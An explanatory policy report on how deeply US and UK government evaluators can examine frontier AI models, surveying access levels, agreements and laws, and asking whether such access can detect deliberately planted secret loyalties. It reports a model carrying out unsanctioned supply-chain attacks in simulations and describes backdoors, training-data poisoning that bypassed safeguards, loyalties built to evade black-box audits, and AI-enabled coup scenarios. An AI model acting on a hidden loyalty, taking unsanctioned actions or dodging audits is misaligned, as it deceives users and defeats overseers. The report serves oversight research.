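# How deeply government evaluators can examine frontier AI models, and whether it is enough to find hidden loyalties

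## The kinds of access and the thing being searched for

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, usually a large language model, which a company trains and sells access to through an app or a programming interface. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release. They also let some outsiders test them, including two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Much of the two bodies' work concerns what a model could help a dangerous user do, such as break into a computer network.

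Researchers have more recently described a different danger, that someone with influence over a model's training could make it covertly serve a particular person, company or state while everyone else used it as an ordinary assistant. Whether a government evaluator could find such a loyalty depends largely on what the developer lets the evaluator do with the model. Access can range from typing questions into the finished product to holding a copy of the numbers that make up the model, with freedom to run, alter and inspect it.

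### From the public interface to the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) shaped the current debate over access. Its main terms come from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's internals without restriction, and grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between. Two later works refined these categories: *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. The RUSI paper covers private evaluators, not government regulators, but the access types apply to both because what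 a tester can learn from a model's internals does not depend on who employs the tester.

The three schemes divide access differently, so this section covers the permissions one at a time, after a rough account of how a language model runs. The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

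The shallowest access is the public interface, where the evaluator sees only what customers see. Charnock and colleagues describe three drawbacks. The company's safeguards hide what the model could do without them, query limits can leave too few answers for reliable statistics, and anything the evaluator finds is in a model already on the market. A developer can fix the last two by lifting the limits and giving the evaluator access before release.

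The next level of access adds token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to give answers other than the one sampled answer a customer sees. Suppose a model recommends a certain supplier once in 10,000 answers. An evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the recommendation at least once. An evaluator with token probabilities who thinks of the wording in advance can feed it in and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, to get the likelihood of that exact wording in a single pass.

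Developers often hide or summarise the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. An evaluator who reads the raw version can sometimes tell whether a model answered poorly because it was unable to do better or because it was holding back. This evidence is imperfect because, as Casper and colleagues note, the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

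A safeguard-free variant lets the evaluator distinguish what a model cannot do from what it refuses to do. Developers train their products to refuse dangerous requests, and often add classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. When a product refuses to explain a nerve agent, the evaluator learns little about the model's ability in chemistry. A "helpful-only" version leaves out the harmlessness training, so the evaluator can test that ability by asking directly. But the variant's weights differ from the product's, so a search of the variant would miss a loyalty that somebody planted in a training stage the variant skipped.

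Fine-tuning access lets the evaluator change a model, not just query the ones the developer has made. The evaluator supplies example conversations, the developer's system trains the model further on them, and the evaluator queries the result. This can reveal behaviour that no prompt brought out. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training, so the dangerous abilities had still been there. Charnock and colleagues list a further permission, the choice of loss function, which is the formula that scores the model's errors during training and so determines how each step changes the weights. An evaluator who controls it can train the model towards goals that are hard to express in example conversations.

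Activations can show an evaluator what the model has registered about a conversation, regardless of its reply. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, or pandering to a user's opinions. A black-box tester can compare the answers given to self-declared conservatives and liberals, and may find no difference in the cases tried. A tester with access to activations can train a classifier to predict from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence against sycophancy than matching answers, because it also bears on conversations that nobody tried. A similar test for loyalty could substitute a possible patron's name for the user's politics, but the result would be harder to interpret. Any competent model has internal representations of a head of state, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, published in 2026, warns that separating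 loyalty from such ordinary knowledge may not be easy.

Gradients measure how much a small change to each input or weight would raise or lower the probability of an output. An evaluator can use them to guide the search for an input that makes the model misbehave, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. This works well on image models because pixels vary smoothly. It is harder with text because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Evaluators of language models therefore use approximations, or change the model's activations directly in what researchers call a latent-space attack. Casper and colleagues see particular promise in these attacks for finding hidden triggers, because some failures are easier to produce by changing activations than through any wording.

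Holding the weights adds few new techniques. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator runs any process on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In their comparison of techniques, this arrangement rules out only copying the weights. A copy still has practical value, because a government body can run it on its own machines for as long as it likes and be sure that the model has not changed between tests. The developer also does not see which questions the evaluator asks or whose names it tries.

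| What the evaluator may do | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model before release | Black-box | Black-box | AL1 |
| See token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | AL2 |
| Read the raw chain of thought | Not listed | Black-box | AL2 |
| Query a safeguard-free variant | Not listed | Black-box | Not listed |
| Fine-tune on its own data | White-box | Grey-box | AL2 |
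| Read activations | Grey-box if partial, white-box if full | Grey-box if partial, white-box if full | AL2 if partial, AL3 if full |
| Use gradients | White-box | White-box | AL3 |
| Hold the weights | White-box | Not listed | AL3 |
| See the training data | Outside-the-box | Separate dimension | AL3 |

Because of the disagreement over fine-tuning, readers can't tell from a developer's report of "grey-box access" whether the evaluator could retrain the model.

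### What the weights leave out

An evaluator can have every permission described so far and still know nothing about how the model was made. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, is in this position unless the developer also publishes the training data. Casper and colleagues call access to the missing information outside-the-box access. It covers source code, documentation, training settings, data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Even the deepest access to the model itself can't replace this information, which an evaluator needs to examine the training data or the developer's methods, or to design tests that fill the gaps in the developer's own.

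Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model as a separate dimension from access to the model. Their third dimension is time, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Developers can also disclose different amounts of information. One might disclose only which topics and websites it excluded from the training data. Another might also give the proportion of material with dangerous uses, and a third might describe the whole filtering process and let the evaluator query the datasets. Hurel and colleagues give training and evaluation data a separate row in their table but rank it on the same three levels as everything else. The full training data and the full weights are both at AL3, so the scale has no obvious place for an evaluator who has the weights but no data.

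Intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, belong partly to each dimension. Charnock and colleagues classify them as black-box access because an evaluator queries them like any other model. In a search for hidden loyalties, checkpoints can help show when a loyalty appeared. If the version the developer saved in March is even-handed about a certain company and the April version is not, the evaluator knows which weeks of training to examine.

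Training data matters because it is one of the ways an attacker can tamper with a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and the text let users bypass the model's safeguards. R1's weights hold no record of what the model learned from each document.

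### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues concluded from their survey that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access and methods the auditor had, and that white-box and outside-the-box access permit far more scrutiny than querying alone. Querying is more limited because an auditor can use it to prove that a fault exists, by producing the fault, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can prove that a fault is absent. There are far too many possible inputs to try. Developers who know the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

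Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed without inside access, by computing an attack on an open model and finding that it also worked on the closed one. For getting around safeguards, this method is a real substitute for access to the closed model's gradients. It is unlikely to help find a planted loyalty, because the open model would not contain it.

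Cen and Alur (2024) make a more general case for querying in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They regard black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have, and see three advantages in it over deeper access: the evidence is definitely attributable to the system, the same test works on systems of any design, and it costs less. They argue that full access to the training process is often unnecessary. Their case study is a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias against specified groups. In a case like that, the auditor knows what to measure and can measure it with enough queries. Their argument holds for the many faults that an auditor can name in advance, but it does not cover hidden loyalties, because the auditor does not know whom the model might serve or when. Cen and Alur also grant that black-box audits cannot show what a developer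 intended, and intention is part of what makes a loyalty an implanted one.

### A loyalty to a hidden principal

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar raised the concern about secret loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone attempting a coup has so far needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. AI systems doing the same work might not refuse if someone had made them loyal to a single leader. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) credits the report with identifying secret loyalties as a threat that needs its own technical work. Davidson has since described a worse version, summarised in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, in which secretly loyal systems take over AI research and tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty.

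An implanted allegiance, or secret loyalty, is a disposition that someone deliberately trains into a model so that it covertly advances a particular person's or group's interests. It can be specified by the principal the model serves, the activation condition, and the resulting behaviour. In the small examples that Lamerton and Roger built for study, the principal was a politician. The activation condition was evidence that a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, and the behaviour was to encourage the user to act.

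They define such a loyalty as a shift in probabilities. Write A for the principal and c for the activation condition, and compare the loyal model with the same model before anyone tampered with it:

P(loyal model's output favours A, given c) > P(original model's output favours A, given c)

When the activation condition c is absent, the two models should produce nearly the same outputs, which makes the search hard. The definition also relies on a comparison with the original model, which an evaluator can make only if the developer provides an earlier checkpoint.

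*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also requires that someone caused the orientation on purpose and that nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. A preference that a company writes into its published rules for a model is an overt loyalty, which the public can debate. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a borderline case. In July 2025, it turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it had not intended this. If that is true, the episode falls outside the definition, though intent made no difference to the answers users received.

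Secret loyalties are related to backdoors, which are older and better studied. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In the simplest kind, a fixed phrase sets off a fixed response. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies both by how widely the hidden behaviour activates and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A model that inserts one particular software flaw when it reads a password is narrow in both respects. At the other extreme, a model looks for a chance to help its principal in every conversation and chooses its own means. Banerjee and Aarne consider basic backdoors feasible already, and thought in 2026 that models might become capable of the broadest kind of loyalty in the near future. The two extremes would be hard for an evaluator to detect for different reasons. Testers will almost certainly never type the password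 by accident. A broad loyalty has many more occasions to appear, but each act may pass for a reasonable judgement.

To test for a dangerous capability, the evaluator sets a task, gets the best performance it can from the model and scores the result. A model with a hidden loyalty and one without may be equally good at finding flaws in software, and would then earn the same score. They differ in whose software they would leave the flaws in, which a test can't detect if it never varies the owner. Tests of safeguards can miss a loyalty in a similar way. Lamerton and Roger trained their models to refuse when a politician other than the favoured one stood to gain, so a tester who guesses the wrong name sees a well-behaved assistant.

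Evaluators do run one kind of test that comes closer, which Hurel and colleagues call propensity assessment. It tests whether a model tends towards deception, sabotage or other covert behaviour. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, evaluators who wanted to adapt it to loyalties would have to list likely principals and put the model in situations where each one's interests are at stake, with matched controls. For instance, they could ask the model to review a contract that favours one company, and then the same contract with another company's name in it. Two hundred candidate principals and fifty situations would require 10,000 comparisons, even before varying the activation condition. A capable model may also notice that it is being tested.

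### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it CAISI, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). The government renamed it again in autumn 2026, as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to the title of its official web page. Most of the public record uses CAISI. Under its mandate the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate does not let it demand a model, license one or delay a release.

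CAISI's mandate includes assessing the risks of using adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The Trump administration gave the centre this task when it restructured it in June 2025, and repeated the request in nearly the same words in its AI Action Plan that July. The passage that Cybersecurity Dive quoted from the plan omits the word "covert" and concerns adversaries' systems "in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy". Neither text assigns CAISI the job of looking for a backdoor or a loyalty in an American model, though neither forbids it. CAISI would need an agreement with American developers to see their unreleased models.

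AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. Rishi Sunak created it as prime minister in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. He has since defended it by saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the launch, ministers argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025.

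AISI also tests what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people then install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This kind of test is closer to a search for hidden loyalties than a capability test is. It measures how often a model takes unsanctioned actions, but not whether the model would take them more readily for one beneficiary than for another.

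AISI cannot license models either, and Britain has no dedicated AI regulator to act on its findings. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, told Reuters (Sandle, August 2026) that AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. That access depends on the companies' goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, made this its main criticism in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group called for a regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for release. Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if it came to seem the right mechanism.

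## What the agreements and laws say about depth

CAISI and AISI see unreleased models because developers agree to show them, but what the governments have published about these agreements mostly doesn't establish which kinds of access each body has. The American government has published only summaries of its agreements. The British government has published whole memoranda, but they contain very little about testing. Both countries' documents rely on the word "access", which neither government has publicly defined.

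### The American agreements

CAISI signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a memorandum of understanding with each company would give the institute "access to major new models" before and after their release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring capabilities and risks and on reducing the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

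A developer could satisfy NIST's phrase "access to major new models" by giving the institute a copy of the weights or a login to its programming interface, even for one day. NIST did not explain who decides whether a model is major, or how long before launch the access starts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

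In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also disclosed that "previously announced partnerships", presumably those with Anthropic and OpenAI, had been renegotiated to match the centre's instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* instead described the three new agreements as the renegotiated ones. NIST did not list the changes.

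The two announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024 NIST wrote of research "across a range of risk areas". In 2026 it wrote of national security and international competition in AI, and no longer mentioned the British institute. The AI Action Plan's request to look for backdoors concerned foreign models, so it gives little reason to think CAISI asked Anthropic or OpenAI for deeper access to their own models.

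The 2026 announcement gives more detail about depth. NIST wrote that "developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", but did not say that the agreements require this. "Frequently" implies exceptions, and NIST did not identify the developers or models involved.

A model with either reduced or removed safeguards would be adequate for a capability test, but the difference would matter in a search for hidden loyalties. If the developer only switches off the filters around a model, CAISI tests the same weights that customers will use, including any loyalty planted in them. A helpful-only variant may lack that loyalty.

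NIST also wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW reported that the models will be tested there, which is more than NIST promised. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so a tester on one cannot query a company's ordinary servers. Either a copy of the model has to run inside the secure facility, or the developer has to run it in a cloud that the government has cleared for secret work. Both arrangements put the weights somewhere new, but neither necessarily lets CAISI's staff open the weights file, retrain the model or read its activations.

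By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also cover "other research", and NIST says the drafters left room to respond to advances in AI. CAISI could therefore have received fine-tuning access or activations without an amendment. A press release that doesn't mention such access is weak evidence about what the contracts allow.

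### The British memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belongs to, has published the full text of its memoranda with three developers. They mostly cover subjects other than model evaluation, such as chatbots for public services, data centres and scientific research.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, mentions AISI in one sentence, in which the department and Anthropic undertake to continue their research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum contains no promise to give AISI access to a model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which followed in July, is even vaguer. The collaboration it describes "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI and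 joint work on safety research and safeguards.

Google made the firmest commitment, in December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company gives AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum lasts 36 months. It doesn't say whom AISI has priority over, and "technical access" could mean as little as sending questions through a programming interface.

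All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and they leave any binding agreements between the parties unaffected. That last provision may matter most, because companies do not usually show unreleased products to outsiders without a confidentiality contract, so the actual terms of AISI's testing are probably in unpublished documents. The dates also suggest this, since Google DeepMind had worked with AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023, two years before it signed the memorandum (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*).

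Isaac and Larter, writing for Google DeepMind, were announcing a second memorandum, on research, which the company and AISI signed at the same time. Google DeepMind listed shared access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas", while AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only data and ideas. The omission of models may not be significant, because AISI presented the research as an addition to its existing model testing. One of the joint projects is on monitoring chains of thought, which would be hard to do without the raw reasoning text. Neither party promised to share that text or explained whether "data" includes training data.

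### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave other American agencies a part in testing by telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are above a certain threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". The order does not name CAISI, but it gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, a consulting role.

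The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models. The access lasts "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can give less time. Thirty days contains 20 to 22 working days, so the longest review under the American order is about as long as the shortest that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations.

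The order sets conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These protect the developer's secrets, but the order has no matching terms on what the evaluator may do with the model. The framework also covers only models above a threshold of hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that secretly served a foreign government but was mediocre at hacking.

Another clause states that this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if large developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the reviews are too short. It also warned participating companies to expect more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own attack testing. Such questions would be more useful for finding hidden loyalties than another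 round of queries to the model. But they are the analysts' forecast, and the order does not require companies to answer them.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

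After officials met technology companies the next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models. If these are open-weight models, the exemption does little to limit how deeply the government can examine them, because its evaluators can inspect them without permission.

By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy was among the framework's critics. CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

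The secrecy makes errors harder to catch. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. That would improve checks on the benchmark but would not by itself give anyone deeper access to a model.

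### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list.

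The two-page accord sets out four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external auditor should then assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the other three layers. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

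The companies agreed in December to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to a White House statement that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quoted from Reuters. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

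Under the accord, the auditor is to judge a company's controls, whereas the December statement refers to the safety of the models. These two tasks need different access. An auditor of controls would want to know who can alter the training data, who approves a training run, and whether the company logs those changes and approvals. Those records could expose someone planting a hidden loyalty, and CAISI could not get them by querying a model. An auditor of the model would need some of the permissions that evaluators use, but no published account of the accord specifies any.

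The company also chooses and hires the auditor, who reports the findings to the company's board. This may work well against a rogue engineer, but it is a weaker defence against the scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, where the person who wants the model's secret loyalty might be running the company.

The words "fine-tuning", "activations" and "weights" appear nowhere in NIST's two announcements, the three British memoranda or the executive order.

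| Document | What is public | What it provides on access |
|---|---|---|
| US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Press release | Access to major new models before and after release |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Press release | Evaluation before and after release; safeguards "frequently" reduced or removed |
| UK memorandum with Anthropic, February 2025 | Full text | Nothing |
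| UK memorandum with OpenAI, July 2025 | Full text | Possible sharing of technical information |
| UK memorandum with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full text | "Priority technical access" |
| AISI research memorandum with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Announcements by both parties | Data and ideas; models only in the company's account |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Full text | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
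| US testing framework, August 2026 | Almost nothing | Unknown |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Full text | An outside auditor, with no reported access terms |

### How AISI went without Mythos 5.1

In August 2026 the British minister for AI told Reuters that AISI saw almost every Western frontier model before release. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without AISI having tested it. The Financial Times broke the story, and The Next Web summarised it in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. No developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. AISI had tested an earlier Mythos model in April, so Anthropic already had a working arrangement with the institute.

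Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a related worry that only the US government would review frontier AI. The British government avoided criticising the company. A spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before.

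Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official explained, "Because they're American companies," and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

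The link between this request and Anthropic's decision is likely but not proven. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it, and the company declined to comment. Anthropic's launch announcement mentioned working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners". The claim of a standing policy is harder to assess. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, which fits the policy only if American testers had finished testing it first.

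The request was also in tension with an agreement between the two governments. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, signed in September 2025, committed them to "advancing the partnership" between CAISI and AISI. It mentioned best practices for measuring models, a better understanding of the most advanced capabilities and staff exchanges, but included no promise that each institute would see the other country's models.

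On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions. If the Telegraph was right, the reversal removed an obstacle but did not require Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1 or any later model.

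Anthropic broke no published promise to Britain. Its 2025 memorandum did not mention access to models, and AISI could not have enforced the memorandum even if it had. Under Google's stronger wording, a refusal would have been more embarrassing but still lawful. Because the arrangement was voluntary, a third party could also intervene, and a request from the White House was apparently enough.

Commentators disagreed about what Britain should conclude. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more of the same and called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered it a loss for safety generally, because he thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on voluntary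 cooperation "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The later reversal is some evidence against McBride's forecast, but it doesn't address Newton-Rex's objection, because AISI both lost and regained its chance of access through decisions made in another country.

### Powers to demand access

The European Union has the kind of power Newton-Rex wanted. Article 92 of its 2024 AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate such a model. The office can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, the Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and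 tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

When the Commission makes a request under Article 92, it must set a deadline and state the fines for refusing. Under Article 101, these can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026.

Whether the Commission could demand the weights is open to argument. Engineers normally use "source code" to mean the program that trains or runs a model, not its weights. "Further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include weights, activations and fine-tuning. But a company resisting the demand could point to Annex VII of the same Act, on high-risk AI systems, which expressly gives certain assessors access to a trained model's "relevant parameters". It could argue that lawmakers would have written the same words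 into Article 92 if they had meant to include weights. The article leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to separate implementing rules.

The Act also applies to models that a company places on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so Article 92 might not have applied to it. The article is also not designed as a right to test every model before launch, which AISI tries to do by agreement.

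To get access before launch, European evaluators have to rely more on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter calls for independent external evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. Developers can skip them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

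The code is far more specific about depth than anything the American or British governments have published. Under the code, evaluation teams should have suitable access to the model, which can include activations, gradients and raw outputs such as token probabilities. They should also have relevant information about the training data. After release, developers should give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures. Developers can provide this access through a programming interface, on their own premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights.

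These terms come close to what a search for hidden loyalties would need, although phrases such as "as appropriate" leave the developer plenty of discretion. They also apply only to evaluators the developer accepts, and give no particular government body a right to test.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has used Article 92 yet. The best-documented European case of 2026 involved ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not hold the Article 92 power and had to negotiate for access, much as AISI does. The Next Web reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks with Anthropic, and still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

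The United States has used legal force to restrict models, but not to inspect them. In June 2026 it imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that cut off foreign users, and it lifted those on Fable 5 in July. This power gives officials a good deal of leverage when they ask a company to volunteer for testing, but it does not entitle them to examine the model's internals. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results and who held the weights, but it gave the government no right to examine the weights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

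A US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give government evaluators nearly every kind of access that a developer can provide. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On request, developers would have to hand over materials that could include the model's code, training data, weights and architecture details. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

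The bill has not become law. Other proposals are milder, judging by a July 2026 briefing from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set out frameworks for transparency and security testing. CRS still treated mandatory federal testing as something Congress might consider.

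## What evaluators are reported to have received

No public agreement defines "access", so the best evidence of what CAISI and AISI could do with a model comes from accounts of particular tests. These accounts appear in company blog posts, AISI's own reports, and system cards, the documents developers publish with new models to describe the models' behavior and the company's testing.

The two institutes first worked together to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December 2024. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists both as pre-deployment evaluations but gives no details of the access the institutes had.

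### The September 2025 accounts

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. Both accounts are far more specific than the agreements.

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, "helpful-only" variants of its models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on which biological content it allowed and prohibited. It also switched off selected mitigations, including the system that bans abusive accounts, so that AISI could attack one layer of protection at a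 time.

AISI could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, which are separate models that read a conversation and judge whether it breaks the rules. When a monitor catches an attack, its reasoning can show what revealed the attack, which helps the tester design the next one. But to learn why GPT-5 gave a particular answer, an evaluator would need GPT-5's own chain of thought, which OpenAI did not list among the things it had provided.

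With this access, AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing its product, improving some of its classifiers and correcting how it enforced its policies. OpenAI said some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to reach without AISI's access and expertise. But AISI was testing the defences around the models, and a tester trying to get prohibited biological information out of GPT-5 has no reason to check whether its ordinary answers favour a particular party.

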